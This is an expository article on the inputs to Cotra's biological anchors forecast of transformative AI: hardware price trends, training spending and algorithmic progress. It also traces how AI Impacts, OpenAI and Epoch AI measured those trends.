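# AI trend datasets and the biological anchors forecast: how the inputs to a compute-based timeline came to be measured

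## How the biological anchors model turned trends into a date

The biological anchors model is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) could transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set it out in a draft of more than 200 pages, which she released for comment on 18 September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). Developers create AI systems by running enormous numbers of calculations, which cost money, so Cotra reasoned that one could try to estimate when somebody would be able to pay for enough of them.

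To forecast a date, Cotra needed to know how fast computing hardware was getting cheaper, how much companies would spend on it, and how quickly researchers were learning to do more with the same amount of computation. Measurements of these trends were patchy in 2020, so she filled the gaps with her own judgement. Soon afterwards, a group of volunteers began collecting data on the same quantities and grew into the research organisation Epoch AI. People still use those datasets, though few now use Cotra's model.

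The model estimates when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on society would be as large as that of the industrial revolution. Cotra was more exact when Daniel Filan interviewed her about the report for the podcast AXRP, saying that the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double every two and a half.

### The units

The field counts computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers. FLOP/s measures how powerful a machine is by the number of these operations it performs per second. A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, performs about 8.6e19 FLOP in a day.

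Training adjusts a model from a random starting state, over a huge number of examples, until it performs a task well. A model's training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which published a guide to Cotra's model in 2022.

Quantities in AI forecasting differ by such large factors that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten. A growth rate can be given as a doubling time, a yearly growth factor, or a number of OOMs a year. If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) a year, or 0.301/T OOMs a year. So 0.12 OOMs a year is a doubling every 2.5 years, or growth of 1.32x a year. A quantity that halves every nine months shrinks about 2.5-fold a year, which is 0.4 OOMs. OOMs are convenient because rates expressed in them add when the underlying factors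 multiply.

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute, so a FLOP achieves more today than it did some years ago. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on the role of hardware in such forecasts, describes this gain in terms of how much better a FLOP in some later year is than a FLOP in 2020. Effective compute is a training run's FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, if the compute needed for a given result halves every three years, a run of 1e25 FLOP in 2026 is worth 4e25 FLOP in 2020 terms, because two halvings have passed.

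### A requirement and a budget

One half of the model is a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra reasoned from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence, and considered how much computation might have gone into "training" it. Her six answers are the model's anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs as a person grows up, and the evolution anchor counts the computation all our ancestors' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Three neural-network anchors start from an artificial network with roughly the brain's computing power and extrapolate the computation needed to train it from the networks that existed in 2020. The genome anchor is similar, but its network has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has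 bytes.

Cotra combined these by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and tallies the results. The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

The other half is a forecast of how much computation a single project could afford in each year Y:

**affordable FLOP in year Y, in 2020 terms = dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020**

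The probability for year Y is then the share of the requirements distribution that lies at or below that product. If the product for some year were 1e33 FLOP, and 40% of the distribution lay at or below 1e33, the probability for that year would be 40%. Cotra did this separately for each anchor, since she gave each its own rate of algorithmic progress, and added up the results, weighted by her confidence in each anchor. She also reserved some probability, 10% in 2020 falling to 3% by 2100, for the possibility that every anchor was too low. Holden Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes the date as the point where two lines cross, one for the amount that AI laboratories can spend and the other for the cost of the training run.

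Epoch AI's table of the results lists probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 with Cotra's preferred inputs. She told Filan that the median was 2053 and that she rounded it to 2050. In August 2022 she revised her own median to about 2040.

These are the dates at which the computation becomes affordable. Cotra used them as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI, which she said could come earlier or later. It could come earlier if several specialised systems together transformed the economy before anyone could train one general model to do it. It could come later if the money and hardware were available but something else necessary was missing. She thought the model was probably too optimistic about the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation would slow progress, and too pessimistic about the distant future, by which time researchers would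 have found approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

### The inputs on the affordability side

Cotra's forecasts cover 2025 to 2100 because she expected a burst of spending before 2025 and slower growth after it.

| Input | Cotra's value | Growth per year | Where it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | 1.32x (0.12 OOMs) in FLOP per dollar | After about 6 OOMs of improvement |
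| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | n/a | n/a |
| Spending on the largest run after 2025 | Doubles about every 2 years | 1.41x (0.15 OOMs) | At 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which itself grows 3% a year |
| Compute requirements, at fixed performance | Halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | 1.22x to 1.41x (0.09 to 0.15 OOMs) in efficiency | After 1 to 5 OOMs, depending on the anchor |

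Cotra based the starting point for the first row on chip rental prices. For example, a hypothetical chip that has a peak of 1e14 FLOP/s, rents for $1 an hour and runs at a third of its peak delivers 1e14 × 3,600 ÷ 3, or 1.2e17 FLOP per dollar. (The rent and utilization are close to what she used in 2020.) The price of computation had fallen slowly in the decade to 2018, probably because chip manufacturing was running into diminishing returns. It had fallen much faster for decades before that, through several changes of technology. Cotra chose a rate between the two, with FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years.

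She also tried to estimate the foreseeable improvements over roughly the next 20 years. More efficient transistors might give a factor of 3 and chips designed for AI a factor of 6. Spreading research costs over longer product lives, lower sale prices as designs settled, and economies of scale would each contribute a factor of 2. The five factors multiply to 144, equivalent to a doubling every 2.8 years. That is reassuringly close to her estimate of 2.5 years, although the five factors are her estimates too.

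*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's numbers with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, reproduces the passages of Cotra's report that explain her spending figures. The most expensive training run in a published paper at the time, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had cost about $1 million. To reach $1 billion by 2025, spending would have to double every six months for five years, which Cotra considered consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could afford.

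She then worked backwards from 2040. The largest technology companies each held between $50 billion and something over $100 billion in cash, and might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion against their market value if they thought transformative AI was within reach. A whole project could therefore cost hundreds of billions. Since a company also pays for staff, data and smaller experiments, Cotra put the total at 2 to 10 times the cost of the final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run itself. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years, which she called "about two". Hadshar's table of inputs gives 2.5, the figure Cotra also used when she talked Filan through the spreadsheet, but the difference matters little.

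To set the ceiling on spending, she looked at national megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's American GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years. Her ceiling of 1% of GDP for a single training run is of the same order. Some readers told her that was absurdly high, while others thought it far less than a rational investor would pay for transformative AI.

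Cotra covered algorithmic progress most briefly. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She argued that researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but nobody can yet aim directly at reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, so progress on it would have to come indirectly. She also allowed less room for improvement in the anchors with low compute requirements, since a low estimate already leaves less waste to remove.

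### A worked example

A requirement of 1e33 FLOP is a fair middle case because it is the median of the genome anchor and sits between the medians of the short and medium neural-network anchors. At the price Cotra adopted in her 2022 revision, 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, the $1 billion run in 2025 buys 3.8e27 FLOP. If requirements halve every three years, algorithms have improved 3.2-fold since 2020, and the run is equivalent to about 1.2e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

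That leaves a gap of a little over 80,000-fold, or 4.9 OOMs. Falling prices close it by 0.12 OOMs a year, rising spending by 0.15 and better algorithms by 0.10. Together they close 0.37 OOMs a year, or growth of about 2.35x a year, so closing the full gap takes just over 13 years.

| Year | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic gain since 2020 | Affordable FLOP in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
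| 2025 | $1 billion | 3.8e18 | 3.2x | 1.2e28 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.5e19 | 10x | 8.7e29 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.1e19 | 32x | 6.2e31 |
| 2038 | $91 billion | 1.4e20 | 64x | 8.1e32 |
| 2039 | $128 billion | 1.8e20 | 81x | 1.9e33 |

The product passes 1e33 in 2038. Spending is still well below its ceiling of 1% of American GDP, which was already more than $200 billion in 2020. The full model would give a slightly later date, because Cotra used S-shaped (logistic) curves that gradually level off towards their limits, while the table assumes constant growth.

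Changing the trend inputs moves the crossing date by only a few years. If spending doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 2, the crossing comes in 2039. If requirements halve every 2 years, it comes in 2036, and if they halve every 3.5 years, in 2039. A tenfold error in the starting price of computation moves the date by 2.7 years. Estimates of the requirement itself differ far more. The median of the lifetime anchor is about 1e28 FLOP, which the 2025 run in the table already exceeds, and the median of the evolution anchor is about 1e41, thirteen orders of magnitude higher.

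### How much Cotra trusted her inputs

When Cotra released the draft, she described its quantitative estimates as "very much in flux". She wrote in it that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". She told Filan that her forecast of algorithmic progress was probably the worst of the three affordability forecasts, because there was very little research to draw on and rates differed widely between kinds of algorithm. She had made up the levels at which algorithmic progress would run out, with "basically nothing to go on".

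Cotra called her forecast of hardware prices the one "most likely to be knowably mistaken", in a passage that Hadshar quotes. Semiconductor analysts regularly publish detailed forecasts of cost and efficiency, but Cotra had neither read them nor interviewed a hardware expert. She considered her numbers reasonable up to about 2040 and murky after that. She used a rule of thumb to set the limit of 6 OOMs. Hardware had improved by 12 OOMs in the previous 75 years and progress seemed to be slowing, so she guessed that it would improve by half as many OOMs in the next 80.

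None of this uncertainty reached the output, because the Monte Carlo simulation covered only the training requirement. The spreadsheet used single values for price, spending and algorithmic progress in each year, with a separate value for algorithmic progress for each anchor. Cotra had some alternative values, such as a conservative $300 million for the 2025 run, but users had to enter them by hand to get a new forecast. The spread between the model's 8% chance by 2030 and its 78% chance by 2100 therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about how much computation is needed.

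Because the requirements distribution was so wide, this shortcut was defensible for the median, but less so for the near term. Open Philanthropy cared most about whether there was a serious chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, because that would affect how much money it put into AI risk and how specific its grants could be. When Cotra changed values in the spreadsheet during the interview, the probabilities for the early years changed noticeably. Starting from $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the probability within five years from 3% to 10%. Removing algorithmic progress cut the probability by 2036 from about 20% to 12%. The levels at which the trends flatten out were the inputs with the least support, but they mattered much less before 2050 because they all take hold after about 2060.

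### Where data enters

Cotra accounted for training data only as something that increases the compute needed for training. In the neural-network anchors, a larger network needs more data points, which can vary in length. For a language model, a data point might be a single word, since each guess can be scored immediately. For a system that plays StarCraft, it might be a ten-minute game whose result is known only at the end. Cotra called this length the effective horizon and considered it one of the largest uncertainties in the report. If every data point takes a thousand times longer, training requires a thousand times as much compute, and the date in the worked example moves at least eight years later.

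The affordability side has no corresponding term. It doesn't estimate how much text or other training material exists, or when developers might run out of it. The model assumes that anyone who can pay to process the data has it, so the supply of data doesn't affect the date the spreadsheet produces. Cotra listed a shortage of data and of suitable training environments among the reasons transformative AI might come later than her dates. Karnofsky raised a related objection, that it might prove prohibitively difficult to set up a process in which an AI gets a huge number of tries at a task such as scientific research.

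## What AI Impacts and OpenAI had measured before the report

By the time Cotra wrote her draft, AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, had spent several years tracking the price of computing hardware. OpenAI had estimated how much compute went into some of the best-known AI results. Even earlier, Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, had surveyed algorithmic progress. Nobody had gathered these numbers for a model like Cotra's, so turning them into its inputs took some conversion and guessing.

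### What a dollar of hardware bought

People had long used the falling price of computation to predict when the hardware for a human-level AI would become cheap. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* takes its long-run rate of decline from a Wikipedia list of what a billion FLOP/s cost in various years. On that list, the price fell by 14 orders of magnitude over 54 years, or tenfold about every four years. The list was a poor source. It had very few entries from before 1997, and its 2015 price was more than ten times lower than any AI Impacts could find elsewhere. AI Impacts tried for half an hour to confirm that price and could not.

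In November 2017 AI Impacts checked whether recent prices were still following that trend and found that they were falling more slowly. It estimated that the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper. At that rate the price halves every three to five years, compared with every 1.2 years on the longer trend.

In March 2020, AI Impacts published a more careful study, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*. The study, mainly by Asya Bergal, covers graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for computer graphics that turned out to suit machine learning. Bergal had to choose which price, speed and kind of arithmetic to track.

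She compared manufacturers' release prices with what shops and resellers charged later. Cards often become cheaper after release, so she trusted the later, "active" prices more. She took 38,138 active prices for 352 GPUs from the hardware site Passmark. A few cards on sale at a huge discount wouldn't affect AI progress, so she dropped the lowest 5% of prices in each short period and fitted a trend to the lowest remaining prices. She had no figures for the bulk prices companies paid, and she left out electricity and rental costs.

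In October 2017, for an earlier page, AI Impacts found that renting a machine in Amazon's cloud cost $0.621 an hour for a customer who paid for three years in advance. The machine ran at about 97.5 billion FLOP/s on a benchmark test, or 5.7e14 FLOP per dollar. Cotra started from the same kind of price, but the AI Impacts figure covered only one machine on one date, so it couldn't show how prices changed over time.

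Bergal measured speed by the theoretical peak, which manufacturers calculate from the number of operations a chip can perform per clock cycle. Real programs run slower. The gap doesn't affect the trend as long as programs always reach the same share of the peak, but new chips can raise the peak sharply before programmers learn to use it. Bergal cited an engineer who knew of nobody getting close to the advertised speed of Nvidia's new Tensor Cores on real tasks.

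The kind of arithmetic mattered most. Single-precision numbers take up 32 bits. Half-precision numbers take up 16, which is enough for much of deep learning and makes calculation faster. Tensor Cores are faster still, but they perform only fused multiply-adds, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step.

| Arithmetic | Years to fall tenfold, release prices | Years to fall tenfold, active prices | AI Impacts' overall estimate | Equivalent halving time |
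|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 | 17 | 5.1 years |
| Half precision | 8 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 years |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 1.5 years |

Over 20 years, the slowest of these rates would make computation 15 times cheaper and the fastest 10,000 times cheaper. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years lies between the two faster ones. Bergal suspected that part of the gain in half-precision arithmetic was catch-up, as chipmakers gave it more of the space on each chip. That kind of gain stops when there is no more space to give. The data for the two half-precision rows also covered only about five years.

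Cotra put the recent halving time at three to four years. She chose a faster rate partly because a technical adviser had told her how much more powerful Nvidia's new A100 chip was than the V100 it replaced. Matthew Barnett, who quotes her reasons in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, found this one particularly weak. He expected the slower pace to continue or slow further, and gave about an 80% chance that her hardware forecast was too optimistic.

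### Algorithmic progress in six fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) wanted to know how quickly an AI might improve through changes to its own software. She looked at fields where progress was easy to measure.

| Field | Progress Grace found |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) | Performance in competitions rose 5–15% a year |
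| Chess and Go | Chess programs gained about 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone of handicap a year over three |
| Factoring | The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades |
| Physics simulation | Roughly half of the improvement came from hardware |
| Mixed integer programming (a kind of optimisation problem) | Some algorithms doubled in speed each year on the same hardware |
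| Machine learning | Gains in percentage accuracy shrank steeply over time, though some vision tasks had recently sped up |

Where the data mixed software and hardware, she subtracted a rough allowance for faster machines from the total improvement. By this method, software accounted for about half of the progress in chess, though the estimates were very noisy. In factoring she couldn't separate the two effects, because computing power had grown 10,000-fold over the same period. Overall, she judged that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

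Grace thought her figures were more likely to be too high than too low. A field may attract attention because it is improving fast, and she knew that people had noticed the examples from physics and integer programming for that reason. She trusted competitions more, because their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how well the programs will do. Satisfiability solvers had improved markedly faster on problems that people selected afterwards than on those chosen beforehand.

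Cotra decided not to examine the survey in detail. In a passage reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post looking back at her forecast, she explained that most of it predated the deep learning boom and concerned other kinds of software. Its results were also hard to convert into the number she needed, the fall in the computation required for a fixed task. For example, converting a gain of 50 Elo points into FLOP requires knowing how many points a doubling of hardware would have added. The machine learning result, a shrinking gain in percentage accuracy, is even harder to convert.

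Cotra used Grace's survey indirectly, through the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He knew Grace's results and thought they were consistent with compute requirements halving every 13 to 36 months. A rough calculation gives a similar range: if hardware doubles in speed every 18 months and software contributes between half as much as hardware and the same amount, software alone halves the requirement every 18 to 36 months. Cotra's own halving times of 2 to 3.5 years (24 to 42 months) start near the middle of Christiano's range and extend beyond its slow end.

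### The compute behind well-known results

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which charts the training compute of 15 AI systems from 2012 to 2017. They chose systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

OpenAI preferred to estimate training compute by counting operations. AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 began the deep learning boom, needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process an image. Each pair is two floating-point operations (FLOP), and training takes about three times as many operations as running the network. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so its training took just under 5e17 FLOP.

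When a paper didn't give enough detail for this, Amodei and Hernandez worked from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58e12 FLOP/s. They usually assumed that GPUs reached a third of their peak, which here gives 5.0e17 FLOP, within a few per cent of the other estimate. They aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. Some estimates needed bolder assumptions. Google had trained the production version of its translation system on 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version in its paper, but with one pass over the data instead of ten. This implied 10 to 100 times as much compute, so they multiplied their figure by about 32, the geometric midpoint of that range.

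Compute doubled every 3.4 months on OpenAI's line of best fit, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. It rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go. Better chips explained part of the rise, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and from their employers' willingness to pay for them. OpenAI's post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which appeared a day after the post, gives that original figure and notes that AI Impacts had not verified the calculations.

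Because of the selection rule, the line follows the projects that used the most compute each year. In an appendix, Amodei and Hernandez listed important papers that had used far less. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models, used about 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero. The chart also had so few systems that its slope depended heavily on the Go programs at the end, and Epoch AI later found a longer doubling time using a larger dataset.

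In 2019 OpenAI extended the chart back to the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the current version of the post, gives a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly matching Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The older estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because many early papers left out details of the computers they used. The booms and busts in AI funding barely show in the data, but the chart excludes expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which had attracted much of the funding.

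### Why a doubling every 3.4 months could not last

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a congressional hearing in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing kinds of hardware. Five years at that rate is 17.6 doublings, or about a 205,000-fold increase. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost roughly $10 million, including preliminary runs. If computation became ten times cheaper every four years, as it had over the long run, an experiment 205,000 times larger would cost about $115 billion. If the tenfold drop took 12 years, as the recent data suggested, the experiment would cost nearly $800 billion, or about 4% of American GDP at the time.

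Carey estimated when the trend would become too expensive to continue. He took $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, as the most a company could spend on one experiment, and $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as the limit for the American government. He calculated that the trend would reach the first limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the second in five to six. (His dates are a few months late because one formula uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years a tenfold increase took.) Specialised chips that made computation another thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by only three or four years. For it to continue after that, the economy would have to grow about tenfold a year.

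Amodei and Hernandez had acknowledged that cost would eventually end the trend, but they thought it could last several more years because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware and companies already owned large numbers of chips for running trained models.

Carey also compared the trend with the human brain, two years before Cotra did. Simulating a brain for 18 years at 1e18 FLOP/s, the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected, would take about 5.7e26 FLOP, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. To reach the compute needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems, the trend would have to continue for decades after the money ran out. These two comparisons closely resemble Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, although her central estimate of the brain's FLOP/s was a thousand times lower.

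In another guest post for AI Impacts, revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel objected to reading the trend as a sign that very capable AI was near. He argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each additional unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would end sooner. In other fields, such as drug development, researchers treat rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign.

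Garfinkel allowed for one reply, which was that someone could estimate the compute needed to match the brain, show that growth in compute would reach that level before the money ran out, and argue that having that much compute would be nearly sufficient. Cotra's model is an argument of this kind. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three steps convincing, and OpenAI's chart was relevant only to the second.

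### What remained guesswork

There was more evidence for the rate at which computation was getting cheaper than for any of Cotra's other inputs, even though AI Impacts' price halving times for different kinds of arithmetic differed by more than a factor of three.

No dataset tracked spending directly, but one could infer its growth by dividing the growth in compute that OpenAI had measured by the fall in prices. This implies that the cost of the largest runs had been doubling about every four months. Cotra assumed slower growth, with spending doubling every six months until 2025. The amount spent was also uncertain. AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental price, but Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that.

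For algorithmic progress, Cotra had Christiano's interpretation of Grace's work and a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Tom Brown. Neither measured how quickly the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was falling. None of these datasets showed where the trends would level off.

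## From a volunteer spreadsheet to Epoch AI, 2021 to 2022

The dataset that later supplied some of the missing numbers began in 2021, when Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos started a spreadsheet of how many parameters AI systems had. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and people usually describe a model's size by how many it has. The affordability side of Cotra's model doesn't include parameter counts. When the spreadsheet had just over 100 entries, Sevilla posted it on the forum LessWrong and asked readers to help extend it.

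### Counting parameters

In June 2021 Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published their results in *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a post that is now on Epoch AI's website. Their dataset covered 139 systems going back to 1952, and as far as they knew it was the largest public dataset of its kind.

They included systems they considered notable, which they admitted was subjective. They looked for papers with more than 1,000 citations, papers that had won an award such as paper of the year, and papers that later researchers cited as seminal. If a paper presented several sizes of the same model, they usually recorded the main one or the largest.

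They also listed the biases in their selection. Academic papers dominated because companies publish less about their products than academics do about their research. The selection also overrepresented recent systems, papers in English, systems the three of them found interesting or impressive, and work on vision, language and games. It favoured papers that made the parameter count easy to find, especially papers about models built to test how large a model could get. This last bias matters most for a growth rate, because a cluster of deliberately huge models in the final years makes the trend look steeper. They had read hundreds of papers and expected to have made mistakes, so they offered $5 for each error found or system added, up to $600 in total.

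They thought the data gave weak support to two conclusions. Model sizes didn't jump in 2011–2012, when deep learning took off, so they suspected that neural networks had been improving steadily and overtook other methods around then. The size of language models, however, began growing much faster sometime between 2016 and 2018. Its doubling time fell from about 18 months to between four and eight months, though elsewhere in the same post they estimated three to five months by eye. Doubling every eight months means growing 2.8x a year, and doubling every three months means growing 16x, so the data could show that growth had sped up but not by how much.

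### Why parameters came first and compute replaced them

Parameter counts were the easiest numbers to get. Many papers state them, and a reader can usually work out a missing count from the model's design. Both of OpenAI's methods for estimating training compute need further details, which papers often leave out. The scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 gave Sevilla and his co-authors another reason to track model size. These formulas relate a language model's performance to its size, training data and compute.

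But a parameter in one model can involve far more computation than a parameter in another. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for any given input, so it can have over a trillion parameters and still take fairly little compute to train. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, had fewer parameters than the 2012 image classifier AlexNet but took almost five orders of magnitude more compute to train. One LessWrong reader answered Sevilla's call for help by suggesting that he plot FLOP instead.

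Sevilla and his co-authors had already described training compute as arguably more important than model size and planned to add it. They did so with a larger team, publishing "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning", which covers more than 100 models, in early 2022. Compute is also more useful for a forecast like Cotra's because, unlike a parameter count, it converts directly into a cost.

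### The parameter gap

Later that year, the group returned to model size in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 238 models. To be included, a model had to have over 1,000 citations, wide recognition as historically important, a record result on a relevant benchmark, or an important practical use, such as in a popular search engine.

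| Models | Number | Growth in parameters per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 OOMs | 39 months |
| 2018 to 2022, all sizes | 129 | 0.9 OOMs | 4.2 months |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 OOMs | 8 months |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | No identifiable trend | n/a |

The growth rate after 2018 depends on whether the large and small models belong to the same trend. A single line through all of them gives growth of about 8x a year. If the two groups are separate, the smaller models grew about 3x a year and the largest didn't grow at all. Villalobos and colleagues preferred treating them separately but warned that splitting so few data points risked overfitting.

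They were also surprised that growth in model size sped up in 2018, because training compute in their data had already sped up in a similar way in 2015. They suggested that researchers had become more interested in language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. If so, some of the increase in size came from a change in the kinds of models people were training.

Almost no models fell in the gap between the two groups, which ran from 20 to 70 billion parameters. Derek Jones noticed it first. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the team fitted an exponential trend with random scatter and used it to generate 238 artificial models on the same dates as the real ones. They repeated this 10,000 times, measured the widest gap each time, and put the probability of one as wide as the real gap at around 1 in 100,000, although 10,000 simulations are too few to measure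 a probability that small by counting. When they repeated the test for language models alone, where most of the gap was, the probability was 2%, which is much less striking.

The team's selection rules also made the gap look emptier. The dataset includes only the largest model from each paper, which ruled out a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. It also left out a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, which met none of the four criteria. The team still thought it odd that so few papers had their largest model in that range.

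They considered two explanations plausible. One is a hardware threshold. A single machine with 8 or 16 GPUs had enough memory to train a model of about 20 billion parameters. Beyond that size, engineers had to split the model across machines, which required a lot of new code, and once they had written it they might as well train a much larger model. But the practitioners the team wrote to had not mentioned this as a major factor.

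The other explanation, which they thought the evidence supported best, is that OpenAI's GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model when it came out in 2020, so anyone who wanted to beat it had to build something at least as big or find a better method. Most of the later models below the gap weren't competing with it directly, and some were for other languages, such as Arabic and Japanese. However, the word-embedding model Word2vec was a similar leap in size in 2013, and no gap followed.

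### The founding

The volunteers became an organisation in April 2022, according to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*. Epoch AI named seven founders in its announcement: Sevilla as director, Tamay Besiroglu as associate director, Villalobos, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn, Anson Ho and Edu Roldán. Cerón was not listed as a founder.

Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists a grant of $1,960,000 in June 2022. Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, so the new group could operate under an existing charity. By the time of the impact report, Epoch had 13 staff, many of them part-time. Its two advisers were Neil Thompson, who had co-written a 2020 paper on the computational limits of deep learning, and Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy.

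The founders wanted to learn when and how transformative AI, which they defined as Cotra had, would be developed. They planned to measure trends in machine learning and to build quantitative forecasting models. The trends would supply values for the models' inputs, and building the models would show which trends most needed measuring. For Cotra's model, those were the three affordability inputs, and Epoch went on to study all three.

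### Whether Cotra's report prompted the work

This plan looks like a response to Cotra, who had invited responses. Barnett's critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, quotes a passage in which she urged readers to make their own forecasts of the affordability inputs and gave them a template spreadsheet. She expected many of them to know more about the subject than she did.

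The evidence from 2021 suggests that the dataset did not originate in Cotra's forecast. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón wrote that they wanted to help researchers and forecasters understand how models had grown more complex, and that they hoped to separate progress due to better algorithms from progress due to larger models. They cited the scaling laws and OpenAI's posts on compute and efficiency, but not Cotra. Girish Sastry, who had led OpenAI's 2019 extension of its compute chart, advised them at the beginning. The quantity they chose to measure also suggests a separate origin, since anyone checking Cotra's affordability forecast would have started with something like the price of chips.

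The volunteers had probably heard of Cotra's report anyway. They thanked the Spanish branch of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to Open Philanthropy, and they published on forums where people were discussing her draft. *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI's current account of its history, describes the volunteers as reacting to hype and wanting more rigour and evidence. It doesn't mention Cotra either, but it is weak evidence about what the volunteers were thinking in 2021, because Epoch wrote it years later, when it was presenting itself as neutral and independent of any agenda.

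The best evidence that the report prompted some of the work is a comment on Barnett's February 2022 critique. The commenter quoted Cotra's remark that her hardware estimates were "unusually unstable" and that an expert could easily change her mind. He said this was partly why he had started looking into the subject, and that he was working on better estimates of what compute costs. The commenter was almost certainly Heim, because he called *Transformative AI and Compute* his own series, and Heim wrote that series, including its third part, *Compute governance and conclusions* (2021).

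Heim started publishing the series in September 2021, three months after the post on parameter counts. Cotra's report therefore helped lead one of the seven founders to research compute, but there is no sign that it prompted the spreadsheet.

In 2022 Epoch AI published Ho's guide to Cotra's model, and the team also tried replacing half of the model. *Projecting compute trends* kept Cotra's estimates of the compute that transformative AI would need, but replaced her forecasts of prices and spending with an extrapolation of the growth in training compute from Epoch's own dataset. That growth already reflects both prices and spending. The paper left out algorithmic progress.

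Training compute had been doubling about every six months. The team reworked Carey's 2018 calculation of when such growth would become unaffordable and estimated that the trend could last another 8 to 18 years, most likely towards the low end, before slowing towards its older doubling time of about 20 months. They ran 10,000 simulations with different growth rates and slowdown dates, which addressed one of Barnett's main complaints, that Cotra had used single values for her affordability inputs. In the median simulation, the largest training run passed the midpoint of her requirements, about 2e34 FLOP, in August 2046, with a 95% interval from 2039 to 2060. They stressed that this was a projection of past trends, not their best guess about the future.

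Cotra's report seems to have influenced how the group used its data more than the decision to collect it. Open Philanthropy's funding probably mattered too. Open Philanthropy had employed Cotra to forecast transformative AI, and when it funded Epoch, it described such forecasting as part of the group's work.

### What has changed since

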